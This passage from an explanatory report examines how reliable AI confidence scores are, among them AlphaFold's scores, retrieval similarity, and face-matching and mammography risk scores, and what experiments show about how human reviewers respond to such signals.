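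### AlphaFold's confidence against experiments

Researchers can check AlphaFold's confidence scores against structures measured in a laboratory. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, did this for AlphaFold 2 by measuring how far each amino acid's predicted central carbon atom lay from its position in a crystal structure. They split the database's "confident" band in two and merged its two lowest bands. The last column below combines their error rates with the share of amino acids in each band.

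| Confidence score | Share of amino acids | Median error | Off by more than 2 Å | Large errors per 1,000 amino acids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 86% | 0.6 Å | 10% | 86 |
| 80 to 90 | 10% | 1.1 Å | 22% | 22 |
| 70 to 80 | 2% | 1.5 Å | 33% | 7 |
| Below 70 | 2% | 3.5 Å | 77% | 15 |

An error of 2 Å (two ten-billionths of a metre) may not matter to someone comparing distantly related proteins, but it can spoil attempts to work out where a drug molecule binds. The scores do track these errors, as the share of large ones rises from 10% in the top band to 77% in the bottom one. Yet about two thirds of the large errors, 86 of 130, are in amino acids that score above 90, because most of the amino acids score that high. A researcher who rechecked everything below 70 would find only 15 of the large errors, and rechecking everything below 90 would find 44.

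These proportions would differ for another set of proteins. In AlphaFold's predictions for all human proteins, only 36% of amino acids score above 90 and 42% score below 70, so a much larger share of the doubtful positions would carry a warning.

The 10% figure also overstates the fault in the score. Even when scientists crystallise the same protein in two different ways, 5% of the atoms differ in position by more than 2 Å. Other errors arise because AlphaFold misplaces a whole section, which the score doesn't measure. Terwilliger and colleagues therefore also compared side chains after removing such shifts. Among positions that scored 70 or more, 20% of side chains differed from the laboratory structure, and 7% of all side chains clearly contradicted the experimental data. For two crystals of the same protein, the figures were 6% and 2%.

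For proteins that bind to each other, a different score estimates how accurately AlphaFold has placed one chain against another. It runs from 0 to 1, so people easily mistake it for a probability. *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality* (Sagadinov, Viliuga and Elofsson, 2026) tested the score on 62,681 AlphaFold 3 predictions of antibodies attached to their targets, using standards for acceptable, medium and high quality. The score got about 0.93 on the pairwise measure of discrimination for all three standards. It did much worse as a probability, with a calibration error of 0.15 for acceptable quality and 0.33 for high quality.

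Calibration is difficult partly because a single number cannot be the chance of passing three different standards. A prediction with a score of 0.8 might have a 90% chance of being acceptable and a 40% chance of being excellent. Sagadinov and colleagues fitted a separate conversion for each standard, choosing the curve that best matched the observed success rates without reversing the order of the scores. This reduced the calibration errors to below 0.03 and left discrimination almost unchanged, as expected from the theory of rescaling.

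Conversions fitted on general protein complexes did not transfer reliably to 304 complexes from another collection. For medium quality, the calibration error was 0.16, compared with 0.09 with no conversion. For high quality, it fell from 0.31 to 0.08. About 30 checked examples from the new collection were enough to bring the error below that of the raw scores for acceptable and medium quality, and fewer were enough for high quality. A laboratory that has even a few dozen known structures of the right kind should use them to recalibrate.

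Choosing the best of several predictions for the same protein is harder than telling easy proteins from difficult ones. Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026), in *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, had AlphaFold 2 and 3 make five predictions for each of 100 proteins unlike those in the training data. The prediction with the highest score was the most accurate of the five about 25% of the time for AlphaFold 3 and at most 35% for AlphaFold 2, compared with 20% for a random pick. The mistakes usually mattered little because the five predictions were so similar. On a 0-to-1 measure of overall shape, AlphaFold 3's wrong choices were an average of 0.01 below the best prediction, and 0.17 below at worst.

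For antibodies, *Evaluating deep learning based structure prediction methods on antibody–antigen complexes* (2026) also describes picking the best prediction as a crucial bottleneck. It traces the problem to AlphaFold's estimates of its own errors, because the existing formula would rank the predictions almost ideally if those estimates were accurate enough. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026) tested AlphaFold 3 on structures released after its training data ended, and found that running it on a different type of chip changed the top-ranked prediction in roughly one case in five.

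### High confidence in impossible proteins

AlphaFold's scores are least reliable for sequences that don't belong to normal proteins. *Folding the unfoldable 2* (2026) reports a test on spurious sequences, which databases had listed as proteins by mistake. AlphaFold 3 gave them an average confidence of 65, and those of 50 amino acids or fewer averaged 81, well inside the "confident" band. The older AlphaFold 2 gave lower averages of 57 and 71. A newer version of a product can evidently be worse at giving low scores to inputs that make no sense.

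Feldman and colleagues also deliberately replaced amino acids in 200 real proteins with unsuitable ones. With 20% of the amino acids replaced, AlphaFold 3's average confidence was still 0.62, on a scale where researchers often treat 0.6 as high. Even with 40% replaced, it predicted much the same overall shape for the average single-chain protein. Nobody made the altered proteins in a laboratory, so their true shapes are unknown, but it is hard to believe that most would have kept their original shapes.

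The researchers suggest that AlphaFold's confidence reflects resemblance to structures in its training data more than the quality of the prediction. Their figures only partly support this. Confidence had a correlation of 0.39 with resemblance, compared with 0.59 with measured accuracy for single proteins and 0.72 for complexes. AlphaFold may also be more accurate on familiar shapes, which would justify some of the extra confidence.

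It is less certain how common such errors are in AlphaFold's public database. *Fold or flop* (Sarti and Cazals, 2026) introduces a check that measures how tightly the amino acids in a prediction pack together and compares the pattern with known structures. In 15.8% of the predictions for human proteins, the check marked at least a tenth of the amino acids as implausible even though AlphaFold had given them scores of 70 or more. Most of these were in long, bent helices. This is a disagreement between two computer methods, and the researchers had no reliable labels to measure how often their own check is wrong.

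The caution zone contains correct predictions too. *Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures* (2025) identifies low-scoring regions that have the packing and geometry of real proteins, some of which closely match laboratory structures. A researcher who deletes everything scoring below 70 will lose these regions.

### Similar passages can give opposite answers

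Question-answering software often searches a collection of documents for the passages most similar to the question, then passes them to a language model to write an answer. The search gives each passage a similarity score, and a developer might use the highest one as a confidence score for the answer.

An old, simple measure shows the problem. It counts how often each word occurs in the question and in the passage, then compares the two lists of counts. The score is 1 for identical lists and 0 for texts with no words in common. Suppose a tenant asks a program with hundreds of leases on file, "May the tenant end the lease early?" The last passage in the table comes from the tenant's own lease, and the first two come from other leases.

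| Passage | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|
| The tenant may end the lease early. | 1.00 |
| The tenant may not end the lease early. | 0.95 |
| Either party may terminate with 60 days' notice after the first year. | 0.29 |

The top two passages contradict each other but have nearly equal scores because they differ by one word. The only passage that answers the tenant's question comes last.

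Modern search software replaces the word counts with numbers from a neural network, so that "terminate" and "end" count as similar. It would probably give the third passage a much better score. But the score still measures how closely two texts are related, and a rule and its opposite are closely related, as are last year's price list and this year's. A passage supports an answer only if the answer follows from it and the passage is true, current and about the right case. A high score doesn't establish this, just as the strong resemblance between the two sisters in the face search didn't establish that they were the same person.

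Even when a passage contains the right answer, the language model may use it incorrectly, for example by missing an exception or adding a detail from its training data.

A low similarity score can still be a useful warning. If no passage scores well, the collection may not cover the subject, and the software could decline to answer. To find out whether the score also predicts correct answers, a developer would have to grade answers to a few hundred real questions and see whether the right ones had higher scores. Some of the questions should be on subjects the documents cover but have no answer in them, because a search without a threshold returns the nearest passage whether or not it helps. A score for whether each statement follows from its passage would need its own test.

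### A caution zone too wide to save work

A signal can also rank errors perfectly and still be of little use if the threshold is in the wrong place. In *RobustDefect-LLM*, Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya (2026) built software that sorts photographs of steel surfaces into six types of defect, such as scratches and pitting. It accepts a result only if the confidence score is at least 0.90 and at least 0.10 higher than the score for the second most likely type. It sends everything else to a person. The software classified 268 of 270 test images correctly.

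| Confidence score | Images | Average confidence | Right | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.60 | 14 | 51% | 12 | Human review |
| 0.60 to 0.90 | 223 | 80% | 223 | Human review |
| 0.90 or above | 33 | 93% | 33 | Accepted |

The rule sent 237 images to review, 88% of the total, to catch two errors. Both errors were among the 14 images that scored below 0.60, so the other 223 reviews caught nothing. With the costs used earlier to illustrate Chow's rule, 100 for an error and 5 for a review, accepting every image would have cost 200. Reviewing the 237 images cost 1,185, whereas reviewing only the lowest 14 would have cost 70. The wide zone would cost less than no review only if an error cost more than about 118 times as much as a review.

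The scores were much too low. The average confidence for the 223 images in the middle band implied about 45 errors, but there were none. Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya acknowledge that the threshold was very conservative and recommend calibrating the scores before anyone uses the system in a factory. The 33 accepted images are weak evidence that the high threshold is safe, since getting all 33 right is still compatible with an error rate of about 10%.

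Adding mild blur, noise and changes in brightness to the images reduced accuracy from 99% to 88%, and stronger distortion reduced it to below 40%. A wide zone could be a worthwhile precaution in a factory with poor lighting, provided that confidence falls along with accuracy.

Lowering the threshold to 0.60 would not be safe either. That figure looks right only in light of the test results, and it depends on two errors. The model had made no mistakes on the 270 images that the researchers used to select it, so they could not use those images to find the score at which errors begin. At a rate of two errors in 270 images, a factory would have to check about 6,750 images to collect 50 errors.

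## Experiments on how people use the signals

Even with a well-placed threshold, a person still has to check the doubtful outputs, and may catch the errors or approve everything, like the tired lawyer in the contract example. To learn which is more likely, researchers have given people AI outputs already known to be right or wrong, with and without a signal, and recorded what they did. Most of these experiments used chatbot answers or pairs of faces, and nearly all the participants were members of the public, not trained reviewers.

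### What people take "confidence" to mean

A person can misuse a good score by misreading it. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight AI users aged 16 to 29 and showed them mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a drug's side effects, with signals such as "85%" or "high confidence". They all wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they disagreed about what confidence meant. Some took the percentage as the probability that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or as how closely the answer followed its source. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked its work: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between these meanings within a single interview.

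How a patient should use a score depends on what it measures. Suppose an answer about a drug contains 20 statements and has a score of 85%. If the score is the probability that the whole answer is right, there is a 15% chance that it contains an error. If it is the share of accurate statements, three of the 20 are wrong, and a patient should check them all to find out which. If it measures faithfulness to a source, the answer can still repeat the source's errors. A patient who thinks the system has already checked the answer will not check it.

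A study of eight young volunteers can show a range of interpretations, but it is too small to show how common each one is. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US adults who use AI at least once a month and found that 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot was not confident about a health question. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways of checking an answer. People were more likely to look the subject up online or read the chatbot's sources.

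The same researchers then ran an experiment with 5,151 US adults. Each participant studied one screenshot of a chatbot conversation for at least 30 seconds. The chatbot gave a right or wrong answer about a houseplant, a physics sum or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some errors were serious, such as a starting dose five times too high. The screenshot had either no signal or one of five signals: a confidence label, a more prominent label in its own bubble, a percentage, source icons, or source icons with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt. The researchers assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right.

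Participants rated the accuracy of answers on a five-point scale. Answers marked as high confidence averaged 3.77 and those marked as low confidence 3.62. Right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so an arbitrary label affected ratings about as much as actual correctness did. Participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones by reading them, and the warnings had little effect on their ratings. Even answers marked as low confidence averaged well above the middle of the scale, although one of the four formats gave the confidence level as only "30%".

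The kind of signal mattered little. Trust was highest with plain labels and source icons and lowest with percentages, although most interviewees had preferred percentages. Once the researchers told participants whether the answer was right, the differences between signals disappeared, and the gap in trust between right and wrong answers grew to almost two standard deviations. This result counts less against the signals than it may seem to, because people who know whether an answer is right no longer need a signal, and in ordinary use nobody tells them.

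Trust fell more after a high-confidence signal (0.57 points) than after a low-confidence one (0.41 points), averaged over right and wrong answers. Warren and colleagues therefore suggest that developers should prefer cautious signals. However, participants only gave their opinions about a screenshot and did not have to decide whether to take the drug.

### Marking doubtful words and steps

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, measured people's behavior. They gave 192 people in the US eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, each with an answer from GPT-4o mini, a small language model. Four of the eight answers were wrong. Nearly all the participants had degrees, and none worked in medicine. Participants could follow links in the answer or search the web before deciding.

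The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 48. One group saw no signal, and another saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with a score for each step. The last group saw words shaded red where the model's token probability was low.

| Signal | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Agreed overall | Participants' accuracy |
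|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 67.4% | 65.7% |
| One score | 76.6% | 55.1% | 65.7% | 61.7% |
| Score for each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 66.9% | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 73.0% | 64.8% |

No signal improved accuracy, and the small differences in the last column could be due to chance. Shading words increased agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%, the only statistically significant change in agreement. With shading, people accepted about six more of every 100 right answers and of every 100 wrong ones, so the gains and losses cancelled out.

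Villavicencio and colleagues think the shading reassured people. When only a few words in an answer are red, the rest can look as if it has been checked. But a common misconception expressed in familiar phrases may not be shaded.

With scores for each step, by contrast, people clicked a link on 31.8% of questions, down from 55.7%, and searched the web on 24.7%, down from 34.2%. The researchers suggest that people treated the diagram as a substitute for checking elsewhere, which would be a form of automation bias.

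People who saw scores for each step searched the web to check 33.9% of the wrong answers but only 15.7% of the right ones. The group with no signal did not check wrong answers significantly more often than right ones. The scores may therefore have helped people focus their checking on wrong answers and reach about the same accuracy with less work. The size of the fall in link clicks is uncertain, because the paper reports that this group clicked links for 11.8% of right answers and 20.4% of wrong ones, which cannot average to the reported overall rate of 31.8%.

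The scores also lowered people's confidence in their own answers, from 4.25 out of 5 to 4.09 with the single score and 3.96 with the step scores. Participants were wrong about a third of the time, so they had good reason to be less confident.

This was a hard test for any signal. One participant reported carefully checking answers on the web and still got only half of them right. The researchers deliberately used the kind of scores a developer could easily get from such a model, without checking their calibration, and some participants noticed that the stated certainty didn't match the quality of the answers. Many people in the group without a signal already distrusted AI enough to check its answers. The experiment is therefore good evidence that adding an untested score may not help educated, sceptical users, but it doesn't show what a well-tested score would do.

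### How machine verdicts shift judgements of faces

Deciding whether two photographs show the same person is a simpler task to study. It is surprisingly difficult with strangers, and error rates of 10% to 20% are common even with good photographs. A machine's answer could help people tell faces apart, or it could only change how much resemblance they require before answering "same".

*Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) separated these two effects. In the 2020 study, 376 volunteers in Maryland took a paper test with 12 difficult pairs of faces. Some saw no labels, while others saw each pair labelled "same person" or "different people". The labels were right only half the time, so they contained no useful information.

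Without labels, volunteers wrongly judged 19% of the pairs showing different people to be the same person. This rose to 25% when the label was "same" and fell to 17% when it was "different". When the pairs did show the same person, volunteers correctly said so for 72% of those labelled "same" and 66% of those labelled "different". Overall accuracy stayed between 73% and 75%. The labels changed how much resemblance people required to judge a pair a match, but didn't make them measurably better or worse at telling faces apart.

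Half the labelled tests attributed the verdicts to a computer and half to a person, but the results did not differ. Yet 18% of the volunteers asked about other people's ability to identify someone said they did not trust it, compared with 8% of those asked about computers. Users' stated trust in a system may therefore be a poor measure of how much it influences them.

A person who defers to a much better system will gain on average, but will also accept some of its errors. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, showed people pairs of faces with labels that were mostly right. In all three experiments, people became less accurate when a label was wrong. The researchers also labelled some pairs "unresolved", much as a caution zone would. People did worse on these than on correctly labelled pairs, as one would expect when the label gave no help.

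Two further results from those experiments are more worrying for human review. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) report that the labels influenced people even when they were told to ignore them. After a round with feedback in which every label was right, people also relied on the labels more and made more errors when wrong labels appeared. A reviewer who sees hundreds of correct outputs in a row may likewise stop looking for errors.

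### Scores on a list of suspects

The police operator described at the beginning sees a list of candidates with scores rather than a single pair with a verdict, which is a different problem. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, tested how such scores affect people. They showed 149 members of the public a surveillance image of a robbery suspect and photographs of three similar-looking men, all presumably innocent. The researchers randomly assigned the men "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84.

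Higher scores made participants see a closer resemblance between a face and the suspect. On a seven-point scale of resemblance, the man with a score of 98 averaged 4.21, the man with 90 averaged 3.58 and the man with 84 averaged 3.20. However, the scores did not change whom participants accused. Of the 149 participants, 110 (74%) picked one of the three men. Of those 110, 34.5% picked the man with 98, 31.8% the man with 90 and 33.6% the man with 84.

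The experiment had no group that saw the same photographs without scores, so the scores may not explain the 74%. Many people might have picked somebody anyway. In a second task with different photographs, where biographical details replaced the scores, 57% picked an innocent man. Of those who did, 51% chose the one with previous convictions for similar crimes, about twice as many as chose either of the others. Biographical details may influence people more than scores do, but the two tasks are hard to compare because the faces were of Black men in this one and White men in the other.

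The order of the candidates could also have contributed to the change in perceived resemblance, because the man with a score of 98 always came first on the page and the man with 84 always came last. Participants were not very attentive. Only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two mistakes in a six-item check on what they had seen. Because the suspect was never among the candidates, the experiment could not show whether a high score helps people recognise the right person.

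People experienced with face recognition software can still misjudge its results. In a 2015 test by David White and colleagues, people searched for a face among the eight candidates that a commercial system had ranked as most similar. Passport officers who used such software in their daily work made errors in more than half of the trials, as did students.

### A graded score or a bare verdict

People who know how close a case is to the threshold could follow the machine on clear cases and use their own judgement on doubtful ones. Carragher and Hancock (2022) tested this idea in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*. Participants judged 84 pairs of faces on their own and then another 84 with the machine's help. They knew how accurate the machine was. The table shows the results for four versions of the help, each tested on a different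 group of about 50 people.

| Help | Machine alone | People alone | People with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| Verdict and similarity score | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| Verdict from a less accurate machine | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| Verdict from a poor machine | 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.6% |

Good machines helped people considerably, and the poor one did no harm. But no group was nearly as accurate as a good machine alone, because people overruled many of its correct verdicts and accepted some of its wrong ones. Adding the similarity score made no statistically significant difference.

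The machine made two errors in 84 pairs. The researchers gave those pairs scores of 0.45 and 0.55, closer to the threshold of 0.50 than any correct verdict, so the score marked both errors as the most doubtful cases. A person who examined only these two pairs and followed the machine on the rest would have made at most two errors. People who saw the scores made about 11 on average, because they also used their own judgement on pairs that were not doubtful.

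If reviewers are wrong 13% of the time regardless of the machine's verdict, then under Chow's rule, reviewing an output that is more than 87% likely to be right makes an error more likely, even if the review is free.

In another experiment, Carragher and Hancock made the machine err only on the pairs that people had found easiest, which more than 89% had answered correctly on their own. Participants still often failed to correct the machine's errors.

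Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, found a benefit from automated face recognition that yes-or-no answers could have hidden. To make the task more like checking passports, they used faces that reflected London's ethnic mix, included only 16 pairs of different people among the 160, and took the machine's output from a real system, which got every pair right. Participants rated each pair from "definitely different" to "definitely same", first alone and then with the machine's output. In one experiment, 54 people saw a similarity score, rescaled so that the threshold was 0.5. In the other, 56 people saw only "match" or "mismatch".

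Seeing a score and seeing only a verdict improved accuracy by a similar amount, although nobody got everything right. The two kinds of help affected confidence differently. People who saw a score changed their ratings a great deal when it was far from 0.5 and much less when it was close. For pairs that showed the same person, the correlation between the score and the change in rating was 0.68. When people saw only a verdict, the two were almost unrelated, so people became relatively overconfident on the pairs with scores closest to 0.5. They were also more inclined to answer "same", which lets an impostor through a border when the answer is wrong.

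This is the best evidence from these experiments in favor of showing people a graded score, but it has two weaknesses. The researchers compared two separate experiments instead of assigning people at random to one kind of help. The machine also made no errors, so people who were more cautious on borderline pairs had no wrong verdicts to catch.

Kokje and colleagues used a real system that made errors. They showed 75 people 160 pairs, 12 of them with wrong verdicts from the system, and added a similarity score to half the pairs. The score raised accuracy by 1.13 percentage points, but the gain came from pairs the system got right. When the system was wrong, people did slightly worse with the score, though the difference was not statistically significant. The score seems to have made people rely more on the system whether or not it was right. Each person saw only six wrong verdicts with a score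 and six without, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

The scale may also have mattered. Mueller and colleagues had moved the threshold to 0.5 and explained it to participants. In Kokje and colleagues' system, the threshold was equivalent to 60% similarity, so a pair could appear as 58% similar with the verdict "mismatch". A person who assumed the threshold was 50% would misread such a case.

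Telling people a system's overall accuracy had no clear effect in these experiments. In a test with 94 people, Kokje and colleagues described the same system as 95% accurate, 70% accurate or of unknown accuracy, and found no significant differences in performance among the three. Carragher and Hancock also found that telling participants the machine's exact accuracy made no difference. These results suggest that the EU AI Act's requirement to state accuracy in the instructions may do little to improve decisions on individual cases.

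### Hiding the score until the reviewer has decided

Stewart and Kukucka propose that face-search software should hide its scores from the reviewer comparing the photographs and shuffle the order of the candidates. A less drastic version would reveal the scores after the reviewer has recorded a decision. The reviewer could then change it, but the record would show the change. Ideally, a second reviewer would examine the same photographs without knowing the first reviewer's decision.

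Research on fingerprint examiners already provides evidence for shuffling results. Stewart and Kukucka describe a 2012 experiment in which Itiel Dror and colleagues randomised the order of search results before giving them to examiners. Despite their professional experience, the examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top and were more likely to call it a match, whether or not it was one.

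There is also a statistical argument for keeping people's judgements separate from the algorithm's. Carragher and Hancock cite research in which averaging the independent judgements of people and algorithms was more accurate than either alone. Averaging helps because people and algorithms make different mistakes, some of which cancel out. If people see the algorithm's score first, their mistakes become more like the algorithm's, and averaging helps less.

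Mueller and colleagues' advice to show people a graded score instead of a verdict is compatible with Stewart and Kukucka's proposal to hide the score until the reviewer has made a judgement. Mueller and colleagues used the same order in their experiment, where participants rated every pair before they saw the machine's output. A system could record the reviewer's judgement and then reveal a graded score with its threshold.

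That would not make the first judgement completely independent. In Mueller and colleagues' experiments, people who had been seeing scores were less inclined to answer "same", even in their unaided ratings, than people who never received machine help. What they had learned from earlier pairs affected how they judged later ones. Here this reduced a bias, but misleading scores could presumably increase one.

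Sending reviewers only doubtful outputs also reveals roughly what each one scored, even if the scores are hidden. Mixing in a random sample of high-scoring outputs, as Amazon's review service allowed, would make the scores harder to guess.

Stewart and Kukucka also suggest adding photographs of people who could not have committed the crime, such as those who died before it happened. A reviewer who picks one of them has certainly made a mistake, so a police force could use these picks to estimate how often its reviewers go wrong. The same method would work for invoices or medical images if a company planted outputs with known errors in the review queue.

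None of these face-matching experiments compared hidden scores with visible ones on the same candidates, so the evidence for hiding them is indirect. Hiding scores could also have a substantial drawback where the machine is much better than the reviewer, because a reviewer who sticks to a poor first judgement after seeing the score would lose most of the machine's help.

### When warnings reduce overreliance

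Some experiments have found that warnings protect people, and that the wording can affect how well they work. Villavicencio and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues in which answers that began "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on a language model when it was wrong. "There is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective, probably because it could be read as a comment on the state of medical knowledge, while the first-person version casts doubt on the answer itself.

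Villavicencio and colleagues cite another 2024 study, by Luise Metzger and colleagues, in which statements about a chatbot's limitations reduced excessive trust. But general disclaimers like these, like the standing notices on chatbots, do not show which answers are wrong.

In a 2025 experiment by Jessica Bo and colleagues, cited by Warren and colleagues, highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but made people more likely to reject correct answers.

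Whether a warning is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose a warning leads people to reject an extra 10% of wrong answers and an extra 5% of right ones. In an experiment with 500 wrong answers and 500 right ones, people would avoid 50 errors and lose 25 good answers. If only 100 of the 1,000 answers were wrong, as might happen with a better product, they would avoid 10 errors and lose 45 good answers. The warning would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did more than 4.5 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. Many researchers make half the answers wrong to study errors efficiently, which makes warnings look more useful than they would be with a more accurate system.

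A signal that ranks errors better puts fewer warnings on correct answers, so it can improve both sides of the trade-off. A 2025 study of programming tools by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, cited by Warren and colleagues, supports this. Programmers finished their tasks faster when the software highlighted the parts of its code that they were likely to need to edit. The study is titled *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, and generation probabilities are the kind of signal that Villavicencio and colleagues used to shade words. A prediction of which code will need editing is closer to what a programmer wants to know.

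A warning also has to lead to a check that people can and will carry out. Warren and colleagues describe another experiment by Kim and colleagues, from 2025, in which people who verified an answer's sources became better at judging when to rely on it, though some overreliance remained. Merely having sources beside the answer made people more confident in their responses. People whom Warren and colleagues interviewed said they might not open a link when in a hurry. They preferred to see the relevant passage quoted next to the statement it supported.

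The effort and knowledge needed to check an output vary greatly between products. Someone checking an invoice total can look at the page and correct a misread digit in a few seconds. The participants with the medical questions had links and a search engine, but they had to find a reliable page, understand it and decide whether it applied to the question. They were still wrong about a third of the time.

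## Clinical studies of score-based routing

Breast screening is a fairer test of human review than asking members of the public about medicine. The reviewers are radiologists, most of whom read thousands of scans a year, and biopsies and cancer registries later show whether they were right. Breast screening also provides the strongest evidence that a graded score can improve results by changing who reviews which cases.

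### One reader or two

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts. Many countries have too few radiologists to keep this up, and nearly all the women they check are healthy. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether a risk score could pick out the scans that most needed a second reader. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, describe the procedure:

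1. After each woman's scan, a computer assigned her at random to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists.
2. In the AI group, commercial software called Transpara gave the scan a risk score from 1 to 10.
3. One radiologist read each scan that scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan that scored 10. If the software failed to produce a score, the scan got standard reading.
4. Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10 the software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists first read the scan without the marks and then switched them on.
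5. The radiologists cleared the woman or recalled her for more tests, and could take a difficult case to a meeting of two radiologists. They had instructions to recall women in the top 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

The software never cleared or recalled anyone by itself. The table shows the AI group at the interim analysis, after about 80,000 women had joined the trial.

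| Risk score | Readers | Women | Cancers found | Women per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | 5,077 |
| 8 or 9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

The score ranked the scans well. The 7% of women who scored 10 had 85% of the cancers that screening found, and the top 1% alone had 56%.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results for about 106,000 women. Screening found 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the standard group. The rest were interval cancers, found between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Radiologists correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups, so AI support did not raise the false-alarm rate.

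Interval cancers were 12% less common in the AI group (1.55 versus 1.76 per 1,000 women), but the difference was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the result narrowly met their standard. It is good evidence that removing the second reader from most scans did no serious harm, but weak evidence that the new procedure prevents interval cancers.

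Radiologists made 44% fewer readings in the AI group, both at the interim analysis and over the whole trial. Lång and colleagues did not measure the time saved. It was probably less than 44%, because the readings avoided were second readings of low-risk scans, which tend to be quick.

The rise in the detection rate is harder to interpret. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, report that screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the standard group, a difference of 76. The published rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the standard group, a difference of 11. Random assignment should have given the two groups similar numbers of cancers, so without AI, many of the other 65 would probably have been found at a later screening or never. Chance may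 also explain part of the gap. Finding a cancer years early can save a life, but finding one that would never have caused harm leads to needless treatment. The types of cancer found are fairly reassuring. Most of the extra ones were small invasive tumours, and although cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue rose from 45 to 68, the lowest-grade ones did not increase.

Removing a reader can't by itself increase the number of cancers found. The routing reduced the number of readings, but the extra cancers were probably found because the radiologists saw the marks and knew the score. The trial tested the routing, marks and scores together, so it can't separate their effects.

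A meta-analysis cited by Lång and colleagues allows a rough estimate of what the missing second readings would have found. In it, two readers found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than one reader, or about 18 in a group of 40,000. If those cancers were spread across the scores like the ones in the table, about three would be in scans that scored 1 to 9, and finding them would take 36,815 more readings.

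That estimate may be too low, because the table counts only cancers that radiologists found. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the software version used in MASAI scored 87% of the cancers found at screening at 10, but only 45% of interval cancers. If the missed cancers were scored like interval cancers, the extra readings would have found about ten cancers. A newer version scored 94% of screening cancers at 10 but did no better on interval cancers.

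*Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* found that 23 of 305 interval cancers (7.5%) had the lowest score, 1. Many of these cancers may not have been visible on the scan, so the low scores were not necessarily confident errors. Lång and colleagues cite research in which only about 20% to 30% of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram.

### Normal tags and alerts

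In the German PRAIM study, two radiologists still read every scan, but the software changed what they saw. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, analysed 461,818 women at 12 sites, 260,739 of whom had at least one radiologist using the AI system. The software, from a company called Vara, gave each scan an internal score from 0 to 1, and two thresholds divided the scans in this group into zones:

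- It tagged 59.4% of scans as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist.
- It left about 39% without a label.
- It treated 1.5% as highly suspicious. The radiologist first read these scans without help, and an alert pointing to the suspicious area appeared only if the radiologist had found nothing.

The alert appeared for 2,233 scans. Radiologists changed their assessment of 1,077 of them, and 204 of the women in those cases had cancer, 12% of all the cancers found in the group. Eisemann and colleagues state that radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers, although the other reader might have caught a few. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were also correct.

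Radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 scans that the software had tagged "normal", about one in 7,700. Finding cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed will take two to three years of follow-up.

Eisemann and colleagues alerted radiologists only after they had reached a judgement, in order to limit automation bias. Stewart and Kukucka proposed a similar approach for face searches. The "normal" tag, however, was visible from the start, and radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged scans and 30 seconds on unlabelled ones. Spending less time on tagged scans is sensible if the tag is right, but a shorter look is presumably less likely to catch a cancer that the software has missed.

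After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 5.7 cancers per 1,000 women without AI support and 6.7 with it, an increase of 17.6%. They recalled slightly fewer women with AI support, though that difference could be due to chance.

These figures are less reliable than the Swedish ones because radiologists chose whether to use the AI system for each scan, and they could see the "normal" tags before choosing. Some read the tagged scans in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because that software could zoom in on all four images at once. The AI group therefore had more healthy women. Without adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, a difference of only about 8%.

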